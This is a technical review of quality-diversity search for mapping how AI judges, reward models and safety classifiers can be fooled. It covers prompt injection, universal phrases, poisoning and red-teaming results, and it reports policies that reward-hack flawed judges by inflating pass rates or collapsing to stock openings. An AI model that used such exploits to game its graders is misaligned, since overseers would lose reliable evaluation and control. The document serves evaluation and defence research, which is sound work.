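# Quality-diversity search for mapping the failure modes of AI feedback judges

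## AI feedback judges and the ways they fail

An AI feedback judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers rely on judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and training or testing a language model takes far more judgments than people could supply. Judges make mistakes, and an attacker can find some of these and trigger them at will. Quality-diversity search is a kind of optimization that collects many strong but different solutions, whereas ordinary optimization returns a single best one. Applied to a judge, it might map the different ways to fool it. The main question is whether it does this better than simpler methods that call the judge equally often.

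### Kinds of judge

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response: $P(a \succ b) = 1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. The score comes without an explanation, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives as the reason for using language models as judges instead.

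An LLM judge is a language model with a grading prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the samples under review and a context, which contains the instructions, the criteria and sometimes worked examples. The judge returns a score for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of three or more. A hybrid type, the generative reward model, writes out a judgment in prose before giving a verdict. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative reward models hold up better on unfamiliar data than models that only output a score.

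Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, whereas outcome reward models score only the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of these step-level models from mathematics and code to robotics.

Safety classifiers have a narrower task. They read a request and a model's reply and label the result harmful or harmless. Earlier validation studies found high agreement with human raters, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found accuracy close to guessing when it compared four such classifiers with human labels on the outputs of models under attack. The test was hard because it included only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so its result can't be used to estimate error rates on ordinary traffic.

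### Where the verdicts go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model (the policy) learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with an AI judge. After training, a system can generate several answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Benchmarks use judges to grade open-ended answers, and red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, uses them to decide whether an attack worked. The same judge family may do several of these jobs, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a final test is circular if it uses the judge family that supplied the training reward.

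In most of these uses, an upstream process searches for outputs that the judge will score highly, and this changes which errors matter. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, given the true verdict, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does. They trained two small language models on sums of decimals, where a program can check every answer, and introduced errors into the checker. Random flips at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly slowed learning. Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and its arithmetic stayed mostly sound, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained without checker errors. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number,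 and accuracy fell almost to zero.

A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage it caused. When a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, performance plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side lowered the error rate but made the outcome worse, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. They also cite work in which simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9 percent of cases while score-only judges resisted them, a result in tension with generative judges' reputation for generalizing well. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a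 policy use a model from the Qwen family.

### Misjudgments, exploits and biases

If a judge marks one wrong solution to a hard geometry problem as correct but would have marked most similar solutions properly, it has made an ordinary misjudgment, which is hard to make use of. If a wrong solution that includes a confident remark about having checked the work outscores a plain correct one, the wrong solution is an exploit, meaning a text that the judge scores higher although it is worse by an independent standard, such as an answer key. If confident remarks raise the score on hundreds of problems, whether or not the solution is right, the judge has a bias, meaning it rewards a describable feature across many inputs although the feature does not make them better.

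A judge's ordinary mistakes can look like bias. LLM judges often vote for their own answers, which looks like self-preference, but a judge is also likely to err on questions it answered wrongly itself, whoever wrote the answer it is judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compared how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51 percent of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Differences in taste can also look like bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) notes that two quite different summaries of a text may both be defensible, whereas a judge that picks a wordy wrong answer to a mathematics problem over a short correct one has clearly made an error.

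For a view of what has already turned up, Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of LLM judges and kept 45. Their main failure types, in general terms:

| Failure type | What happens | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone plants a hidden trigger in the judge's training data | Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the attacker's score |
| Rubric manipulation | Small edits to the grading criteria shift verdicts in one domain while benchmark results hold | Accuracy on harmlessness fell by up to 27.9% |
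| Prompt injection | The text under review contains instructions to the judge | Optimized versions succeeded 89–99% of the time on average |
| Universal phrases | One short phrase raises the score of almost any text | Absolute scoring proved weaker than pairwise comparison |
| Character-level changes | Extra symbols alter how the judge splits words into tokens | Detection of unsafe content fell by 12% on average |
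| Empty answers | Punctuation or a stock opening stands in for a solution | Some judges accepted up to 80–90% of them |
| Biases without an attacker | The judge rewards position, length, a tone of authority and the like (twelve types) | Varies by judge and task |

The percentages come from different judges and measures, so they can't be used to rank the rows. The rows are also sorted as a security reviewer would sort them, mostly by where an attacker gets in. Wang and colleagues sort by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length up to tampering with the tests. A developer can't learn from either scheme how many distinct weaknesses a particular judge has.

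### Training that raised scores and left accuracy flat

A judge can go badly wrong even when no one is attacking it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied self-play, in which one model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. Zhou used Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The judge saw the question and the proposed answer but no reference answer. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and training pushed it towards one it had accepted and away from one it had rejected. Zhou separately checked whether the final answer exactly matched the known solution, and hid this check from the model in both roles. The answer format suppressed written reasoning to keep accuracy low on purpose, so that the model would make plenty of errors.

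After two rounds of training, the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent on the full test set of 1,319 problems, while the model's true accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead and kept everything else unchanged, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

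Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the new errors more often. A Gemma judge went from accepting 76 percent of the wrong answers to accepting 92 percent, and a Qwen judge more than three times the policy's size went from 57 to 77 percent. Even when judges from three model families had to agree unanimously, they accepted 55 percent. The accepted wrong answers were on average shorter than before, so length does not explain the increase. In a smaller audit, making the judge write down its own answer before comparing reduced false acceptances to 1.2 percent, against 71.9 percent for a prompt that only told the judge to recompute.

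The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy is $(1-a)F - aM$, where $a$ is the accuracy, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $M$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can never exceed $1-a$, so the judge can't overstate the accuracy of a mostly correct policy by much. With written reasoning restored, accuracy was 76 to 88 percent and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. With a Gemma policy, the effect appeared in only three runs in five.

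Selecting outputs with a judge can inflate its pass rate even without training. Zhou sampled sixteen solutions to each of 120 programming problems and let the judge pick among them. As the number of candidates rose from one to sixteen, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the unit-test pass rate barely changed. These figures measure how often the judge was wrong, but not whether the errors it accepted were of one kind or many.

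### Ordinary attacks and why they repeat themselves

Ordinary adversarial optimization is a single-objective search, meaning it looks only for the top score. Its simplest form is best-of-N, which draws many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is a version of best-of-N that also scrambles characters at random, with up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, because much of its apparent success was error in the judge.

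Other methods use feedback from earlier attempts. In iterative rewriting, a second language model revises the text based on the judge's verdict on its last attempt. Gradient methods need access to a model's weights, and swap tokens one at a time to make the desired output more likely. One such attack on LLM judges, described in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, is designed to get the desired verdict, to get it wherever the text appears in the list, and to look natural enough to escape detection. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, making it more likely to produce whatever succeeded before.

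Each of these methods searches for a higher score, and a tenth copy of a working trick scores as well as the first example of a new one. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. Suppose that in a batch of sixteen attempts, three succeed by a common trick and one by a rare trick. A standard method subtracts the batch's mean success from each result and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every success a weight of about +1.7 and every failure about −0.6. Both tricks get the same weight per attempt, but the common trick gets it three times, so the next batch will tend to contain more of it, and the effect repeats in later batches.

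A policy trained against a flawed judge can learn to exploit the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that overrated stock openings, until 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of one such opening. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and became stuck within about 170 steps.

The most detailed measurements of narrowing come from attacks on language models, where a judge scores the attacks but is not their target. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The paper measured diversity by converting each attack to a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between attacks on the same request. Over 24 updates, diversity fell to 63, 61 and 63 percent of the untrained attacker's level in three runs, while the success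 rate of first attempts rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs diversity rose before it fell, so a short attack might not show the decline.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that the attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner against a defender that never changed than against one that adapted, which suggests that the narrowing doesn't happen only because the defender closes off options. By the last four iterations against the unchanging defender, 80 to 92 percent of attacks shared the same first four words. Successful attacks were already less varied than attacks in general at the first iteration, and an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The overlap in longer stretches of wording hardly changed, which is consistent with the attacker phrasing one approach in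 many ways. Each condition was run only once, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

Other red-teaming studies report similar but less dramatic results. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that several earlier methods, including one that rewarded novelty, converged on a single category of harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers succeeded more often than the base model, but the base model's successful attacks were slightly more varied. Adding a reward for diversity helped some runs and ruined others.

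Repairing a judge against known exploits can leave it open to others. Gupta and Joshi report on judges retrained to reject a set of known triggers. False acceptances during later training dropped from an average of 655 to 42, yet a fresh search found new triggers that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. To find the remaining ways to fool a judge, one could keep alternating attack and repair, sample at random, or work through a list of suspected weaknesses by hand. Quality-diversity search instead keeps an archive of the best example found in each region of a map, so that a stronger exploit of an old kind does not displace a weaker one of a new kind.

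## How a quality-diversity search works

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with the example of a robot designer who may want to see the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, not only the fastest overall.

### The MAP-Elites loop

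The user first chooses two functions. The quality function f(x) gives each candidate x a number, such as a robot's speed. The descriptor b(x) measures the features the user wants to sort candidates by, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature's range into intervals produces a grid. Each cell holds at most one candidate, called its elite. The grid and its elites together are called the archive.

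For a judge, a candidate might be an altered version of a correct answer. Its quality can be how much higher the judge scores it than the original, counted only if an independent check finds that the alteration made the answer worse. The descriptor might be the type of alteration and the amount of text changed.

```
archive = empty grid
for each seed x:
    insert(x)
while query budget remains:
    parent = random elite from the archive
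    x = varied copy of parent
    insert(x)
return archive

insert(x):
    q = f(x)                  # calls the judge
    c = cell containing b(x)
    if c is empty or q > quality of the elite in c:
        store x and q in c
```

Mouret and Clune seed the archive with random candidates. Random strings of text are rarely usable answers, so searches over text usually start from written examples. *DéjàQ* (2026), which evolves problems for training a language model, starts from seed problems. The dimensions of its grid are categories instead of numerical ranges.

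The loop then picks an elite uniformly at random, so a weak elite becomes a parent as often as a strong one. It makes a varied copy, measures the copy's quality and descriptor, and finds the cell for that descriptor. The loop stores the copy if the cell is empty or the occupant has lower quality, and otherwise discards it, so candidates compete only within a cell.

Weak elites are worth keeping partly because they can lead to strong ones elsewhere on the map. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks for a pattern-recognition task and traced the ancestry of the elites. Most had parents from nearby cells, but over many generations their lineages often crossed large parts of the map. MAP-Elites also filled more cells than three alternatives given the same number of evaluations. Random sampling came second, ahead of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance.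 The paper is a draft with preliminary data, but the ranking suggests that random sampling may cover more of the map than an ordinary attack.

The same loop can be used to search for failures. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used it on a football video game, with a grid of ball positions and a score for how much worse the tested player did than a reference player. Samvelyan also used it on language models, under the name Rainbow Teaming.

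### A worked example

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a simple algorithm that keeps a population of the best candidates found so far. Like MAP-Elites, this algorithm picks a random member at each step and varies it, but the new candidate replaces the worst member of the whole population if it scores higher. In the comparison, both algorithms have room for the same number of candidates, start with the same number of random ones and vary them in the same way. They differ only in which candidates a new one competes with, and the paper's proofs about running time depend on this difference.

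As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester sorts exploits by three types of alteration (padding, overwriting and repetition) and three sizes (small, medium and large), which gives nine cells. Six candidates arrive one at a time. All have passed the independent check, so each gain comes from a real exploit.

| Candidate | Gain | In the archive | Gains in a population of three |
|---|---|---|---|
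| Padding, small | 0.10 | Fills an empty cell | 0.10 |
| Padding, medium | 0.22 | Fills an empty cell | 0.22, 0.10 |
| Overwriting, small | 0.04 | Fills an empty cell | 0.22, 0.10, 0.04 |
| Padding, medium | 0.18 | Loses to the occupant (0.22) | 0.22, 0.18, 0.10 |
| Repetition, large | 0.07 | Fills an empty cell | 0.22, 0.18, 0.10 |
| Padding, large | 0.29 | Fills an empty cell | 0.29, 0.22, 0.18 |

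The archive ends with five exploits of three types, while the population ends with three padding attacks from two cells. Every new candidate in the population will therefore descend from a padding attack, whereas a new candidate in the archive has a two-in-five chance of starting from another type of exploit.

The population is small here so that crowding happens quickly. A population of nine would have room for all six candidates, but once additional padding attacks filled the other three places, further ones would push out the overwriting and repetition exploits, which have the lowest gains.

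Three measures are common for results of this kind. The best score is the highest quality in the archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a candidate. The QD-score is the sum of the quality of all the elites:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c\ \text{filled}} f(\text{elite of } c)$$

In the example, the archive has a best score of 0.29, a coverage of 5/9 and a QD-score of 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.29 = 0.72. If the tester sorts the population into the same grid, the population also has a best score of 0.29, but its coverage is 2/9 and its QD-score is 0.51.

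For judges, coverage needs two measures. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) separates visit coverage, the share of cells in which the search tested a valid candidate, from exploit coverage, the share in which it found an exploit. If the search had tested a medium overwriting attack with a gain of zero, visit coverage would have risen to 6/9 and exploit coverage would have stayed at 5/9.

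The QD-score depends heavily on the grid, so scores are comparable only on the same grid. If the tester had divided the medium sizes into two ranges, the two medium padding attacks might have landed in separate cells, raising the QD-score to 0.90 without any new exploit. The sum also works only if quality is never negative, since filling a cell with a negative value would lower it. Because the QD-score combines the number of filled cells with the strength of their elites, three elites with gains of 0.24 would score the same 0.72 as the five in the example. Reporting coverage and best score next to it distinguishes these cases.

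### Ways of varying text

When a robot's design is stored as a list of numbers, adding a little noise to the numbers gives another valid design. Small random changes to text mostly produce typos, so a search over text needs another way to make varied copies.

The simplest way to generate variations is to use a fixed list of edit operators. Shihab and Afrin use five operators, which add an unjustified conclusion, add plausible-looking verification steps, present a wrong conclusion in authoritative mathematical language, replace the final number with a nearby wrong one, or repeat the wrong answer. Each operator has five magnitudes, which set how much text changes. For every correct solution, the search tries one seed per operator and then 40 variations, each made by changing the operator or the magnitude of an existing elite.

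Fixed edits take little compute and are easy to reproduce, and it is clear exactly what changed. But the search can't discover a type of attack that is missing from the list. Another problem is that choosing an edit also chooses the cell, because the operator and the magnitude are the two dimensions of the grid in this design. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when one can move directly through the grid like this, because one can try every cell instead. With 25 cells and 45 judge calls per solution, enumeration could test each cell once and have 20 calls left.

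A language model can produce variation that nobody listed in advance. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used this to evolve opinion pieces, stories and poems. In most of their experiments, the search put a few existing texts into a prompt, and the model continued with a similar one. Another language model rated the quality of each new text and determined its cell, for example by placing a story between romance and horror. The search reached higher QD-scores than four simpler methods in runs of 2,000 iterations. One of those methods, which kept only the 100 highest-rated texts, did not significantly outperform repeated sampling from a fixed prompt.

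With a more capable model, the search can use an instruction instead of examples. For the poems, Bradley and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite an elite in a different genre and tone, on a grid of five genres and five tones. After 200 iterations the QD-score was 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written from scratch and 99 for 200 rewrites of one seed poem. Most of the gain over writing from scratch therefore came from combining rewriting with the archive. Some cells stayed empty, including ones for limericks.

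To fill such gaps, the search can target a specific cell. Bradley and colleagues drew a genre and a tone at random and told the model to rewrite the chosen poem to match them. By QD-score, this worked about as well as asking for a new poem of the chosen genre and tone with no parent. The archive may therefore add little when a model can write for any cell on request.

Judge exploits are probably harder to produce on request than poems. A language model can easily write a long wrong answer in a confident tone, which puts it in the right cell, but the judge may not overrate it. A parent that has already fooled the judge may contain the wording responsible, and a rewrite can carry that wording into a new cell. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to beat direct requests.

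The creative writing experiments also seem to have produced accidental judge exploits. Human ratings mostly agreed with the AI scorer, but the agreement weakened among texts that the scorer rated between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found wording the scorer overrated. Someone testing judges would want to collect these texts, even though they are a defect when the goal is good stories.

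### Changes to the archive

Adding dimensions makes a grid unmanageable. With five intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 25 cells, five give 3,125 and ten give almost 10 million. Most cells then stay empty, and candidates rarely compete for the same cell, so there is little pressure to improve. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that lets the user fix the number of cells. The method places one centre point per cell at random, along with a much larger number of sample points. It assigns each sample point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres are well spread. Each candidate then belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

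The drawback is that the cells no longer have descriptive names. A tester can tell a developer that a judge fails on "padding, large", but with "region 17" someone would have to read the examples and work out what they have in common. The method also needs the range of each feature in advance.

Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, do away with cells. Their method looks at each candidate $i$, finds the $k$ nearest candidates that have higher quality, and computes the average distance to them:

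$$\tilde f_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in K_i} \lVert d_i - d_j \rVert$$

Here $d_i$ is the candidate's descriptor and $K_i$ is the set of those $k$ better neighbours. The search keeps the candidates with the largest values. A candidate gets an infinite value if no other candidate is better, so the search always keeps it.

In another invented example, the descriptor is the share of an answer that is added text, and $k$ is 1. Exploit A has a descriptor of 0.8 and a gain of 0.29, B has 0.7 and 0.22, and C has 0.1 and 0.04. A has no better competitor, so its value is infinite. B's nearest better competitor is A, at a distance of 0.1, and C's nearest better competitor is B, at a distance of 0.6. With room for only two, the search keeps A and C, although B's gain is more than five times C's.

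This fixes two problems with the grid, because the user doesn't have to set ranges and the search doesn't waste places on cells that can't be filled. On simulated walking robots, the method significantly outperformed MAP-Elites in the two tasks where some behaviours were impossible, and did about equally well in the third, where the grid fitted the task. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared archives with and without a grid by sorting both sets of results into a separate random partition and computing coverage and QD-score there. The method is harder to apply to judges in practice because it needs distances between descriptors, and there is no obvious distance between padding and repetition.

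*From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search could improve on choosing parents at random, using the gridless method on a simulated arm and two walking robots. It found some signs that a parent's offspring would survive for 1,000 generations, such as a long line of ancestors, but favouring parents with these signs didn't help. In one task, a moderate preference for high-quality parents did as well as random choice, while a strong preference cut the QD-score by 64 percent. The best score hardly changed, but coverage fell from nearly complete to about half. At least on these robotics problems, a strong preference for successful parents brought back the narrowing that the archive was meant to prevent.

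The most recent change treats quality-diversity search as multi-objective optimization, the branch of optimization that deals with many goals at once. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, spread a large number of target points, for example 10,000, over the space of descriptors. At target $b_m$, a candidate is worth

$$v_m(x) = f(x)\, e^{-\lVert b_m - b(x) \rVert^2/\gamma^2}$$

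so its value fades with distance at a rate set by $\gamma$. The search then looks for a small set of candidates in which every target has at least one member that serves it well. One way to score the set is to take the best value at each target and add these up. With one target per cell, and a value that dropped to zero at the cell's border instead of fading, this would be the ordinary QD-score.

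Recasting the problem this way removes the hard borders between cells. In a grid, a padding attack just below the limit between small and medium counts for nothing in the medium cell, but here it counts almost as much as one just above the limit. On a benchmark that composes images from circles, the best version of Lin and colleagues' method reached a QD-score of 5,678, compared with 5,086 for the best earlier method and 1,144 for Dominated Novelty Search. On a benchmark that searches an image generator's inputs, an earlier method scored higher, at about 13,400 against 7,400. Lin and colleagues' method also needs to compute how quality and descriptor change with small changes to the candidate. Text changes in whole tokens, and many judges only return a score, so the method doesn't apply directly to most searches for judge exploits.

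### Noisy scores and lucky elites

MAP-Elites assumes that measuring a candidate twice gives the same result. A deterministic reward model meets this assumption, but an LLM judge may not. In experiments by Bradley and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by up to one point out of ten, which is enough to determine which of two similar candidates the search keeps.

The archive makes such noise worse because it keeps the highest score measured in each cell. Suppose 20 altered answers land in one cell and none of them really raises the judge's score, but the measured gains vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.09 on average, so the cell will appear to contain an exploit. Only a luckier candidate or a real exploit with a larger gain can then replace it.

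*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes archives in which most elites are lucky in this way. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than a rival method on a simulated hopping robot. But when the researchers replayed the MAP-Elites archive, its elites performed worse than recorded.

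Noise in the descriptor causes a different error. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty sensor that registers a four-legged walk as three-legged. The four-legged walk is then stored in the three-legged cell, and no real three-legged walk is fast enough to replace it. A language model that labels the tone or topic of a text could misplace an exploit in the same way.

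The obvious remedy is to measure every candidate several times and use the average. This can take many measurements, and *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) mentions earlier studies that measured each candidate's descriptor 100 times. Adaptive sampling needs fewer because it concentrates them on elites and the candidates that might replace them. A new candidate can replace an elite only if it is still better after the same number of measurements, and the search measures an elite again whenever it outperforms a new candidate. Repeated measurement may show that an elite belongs in another cell, and moving it can leave its old cell empty. The archive therefore keeps several candidates per cell, so that another can take its place.

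Deep grids also keep several candidates per cell, but let any newcomer replace any of them, even a better one. This stops candidates that scored well by luck from staying long, but it also displaces good ones, and Flageat and Cully note that the method struggles to settle on the best solutions.

The 2025 method by Flageat and colleagues keeps eight candidates per cell and reserves a quarter of the budget for remeasuring existing elites. In a round of 128 measurements, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to elites. The search removes those elites from the archive, adds the new measurements to their records, and lets them compete for a place again. On standard benchmarks, this method did at least as well as the best existing method for each task. With a budget of only 45 judge calls, a quarter would allow about 11 repeat measurements.

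However the search is run, its own records are a poor basis for reporting results. Flageat and Cully measure each elite another 512 times after the search, take the median, and rebuild the map from these values. They don't count these measurements toward the budget because they use them only to evaluate the method. A tester who pays for each judge call could use fewer repeats, but would still need some before calling an elite an exploit.

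### Judge calls and empty cells

Even without noise, the search needs many measurements. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, names this as a weakness of MAP-Elites. The robotics experiments by Calamita and colleagues created 256 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, or 2.56 million per run. An advantage that takes millions of measurements to appear may never show up in a search limited to 45 or even 2,000 calls to a judge. Each candidate can also require calls to other models to write it, assign its cell and check whether the judge is wrong. These calls add to the cost of the search but don't count towards the query budget.

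Mouret proposes reducing the number of measurements by using the similarity between elites, which tend to have much in common even when they behave differently. Another approach, used in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), is to train a fast model to predict the score and use its predictions for most of the search. This is risky when the aim is to find a judge's errors, because the search will also find the stand-in model's errors. Bradley and colleagues found that pre-trained stand-ins were easier to game on text than prompted language models. The real judge would still have to score every promising candidate.

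Some cells will stay empty however long the search runs. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell can be empty because no candidate with those features exists or because the search has failed to produce one. For instance, a walking robot can't have both feet off the ground all the time, and an attack that overwrites a single number can hardly be large. For exploit coverage, a cell can also be empty because the search tested candidates in it and the judge scored them properly.

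These reasons call for different responses, but they look the same on a map that shows only exploits. They also affect the coverage percentages. In the worked example, if medium and large overwriting attacks are impossible, the archive has covered five of seven possible cells, or 71 percent, rather than five of nine, or 56 percent. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled. Nobody knows this number for most problems, so one has to estimate it by counting the cells that any method has filled in any run. The estimate leaves out cells that every method missed, so it can make coverage look more complete than it is.

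## How the search knows that the judge is wrong

A high score does not show that a judge has failed, because the text may deserve it. A search for failures therefore needs an independent reference check, which can be an answer key, a stronger judge, a second reward model or a person. The archive can only contain failures that this check detects.

### A checkable answer

The strictest reference is a program that checks a final answer, which is what Shihab and Afrin use to search for exploits of process reward models. Let $x$ be a problem with a worked solution, $\tau$ an edit to the solution and $S$ the judge's overall score, between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The exploit gain is

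$$\ell(x,\tau)=\mathbf{1}\{q(x)=1,\ q(\tau(x))=0\}\times\max\big(S(\tau(x))-S(x),\,0\big)$$

The first factor is 1 if the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one and 0 otherwise. The second is the rise in the judge's score, or zero if the score fell. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution 0.62. An edit that makes the answer wrong and raises the score to 0.80 has a gain of 0.18. The gain is zero if the edit raises the score to 0.80 but leaves the answer correct, or if it makes the answer wrong but lowers the score to 0.60.

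Shihab and Afrin count any gain, however small, but recommend a threshold above numerical error for practical use. The threshold matters because one of their reward models produced hundreds of gains, none larger than 0.005. They also treat the rule that combines step scores into an overall score as part of the judge. The same step scores can yield an exploit if the rule averages them but none if it takes the lowest.

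The definition leaves out some serious errors. If a judge gives a correct solution 0.95 and a corrupted version 0.94, the gain is zero, although a system that accepts everything above 0.9 would accept both. The check also can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, an error that process reward models are supposed to catch. And if a correct answer appears in an unexpected format, a program that requires an exact match will mark it wrong and may report an exploit that isn't there.

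A gain also doesn't explain why the judge was fooled. When Shihab and Afrin replaced their deceptive edits with a wrong number and harmless padding, they still found exploits, so the deceptive wording wasn't needed to fool the judge.

Sometimes a search finds no exploits because the measurement failed. In one of Shihab and Afrin's tests, their program couldn't read a reward model's output and recorded a score of zero for every step. No edit could produce a gain, so the model would have looked perfectly robust. They excluded the run. A tester can catch this fault by first confirming that the recorded scores match known outputs of the judge.

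### A stronger judge and matched pairs

Most of the texts that judges grade have no answer key. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a stronger language model as the reference, and they test features instead of individual texts. A feature $A$ is anything one can describe in words and recognize in a text, such as extra spaces between words. For each sampled response, another language model writes two versions that are as similar as possible, except that one has the feature and the other doesn't. These are called counterfactual pairs. The bias strength is the average difference in reward:

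$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A=1})-r(x,y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions with and without the feature. The reference judge compares the same pairs, and its win rate $J(A)$ is the share in which it prefers the version with the feature, with ties counting as half. The feature is a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$, meaning that it raises the reward model's score but the reference judge picks the version without it more often than the version with it. For triple spaces between words, one batch of pairs gave a bias strength of 0.41 and a win rate of 0.03.

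Unlike exploit gain, bias strength is an average, so it can hide effects that cancel out. If a feature raises the reward by one point on half of the prompts and lowers it by one point on the other half, its bias strength is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore search one topic at a time. For example, the reward model they tested favoured lists in how-to guides, but not in a broad mix of prompts. The size of $R(A)$ also depends on the reward model's scale, so it isn't comparable across reward models.

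Adding one feature may also change others. A version with more examples will usually be longer, and the reward model may be responding to the length. Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits and repeat the final tests with rewriting models from three companies, since different models are less likely to introduce the same side effect. They also correct for the number of features tested, then manually remove features people wouldn't object to.

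The rule is stricter than the ordinary idea of a bias. If a reward model favours a stock closing phrase that makes the response no better, but the reference judge has no preference, $J(A)$ is 0.5 and the phrase does not count as a bias. The rule also misses any feature that both the reward model and the reference judge favour. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference and expect the choice to matter little as long as the model is capable and well aligned. This is plausible for triple spaces, but less so for a confident tone, which LLM judges often favour too.

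### Disagreement between reward models

A second reward model can serve as the reference even if it is no better than the first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a method called Adv-RM on this idea. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and the second reward model $R_2$ scores very low. The attacking model's reward is

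$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The attacker is therefore rewarded for disagreement only when the target scores its response above that average. Maximizing disagreement alone could produce responses that both models score highly, but to different degrees. Bukharin and colleagues avoid this by giving the second model's low score more weight, trying values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12.

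Each part of the method mattered in a test that used a third reward model as a proxy for human values. By a strict measure, the full method succeeded on 93 percent of prompts. It succeeded on 16 percent when the two models had equal weights, and on none without the threshold.

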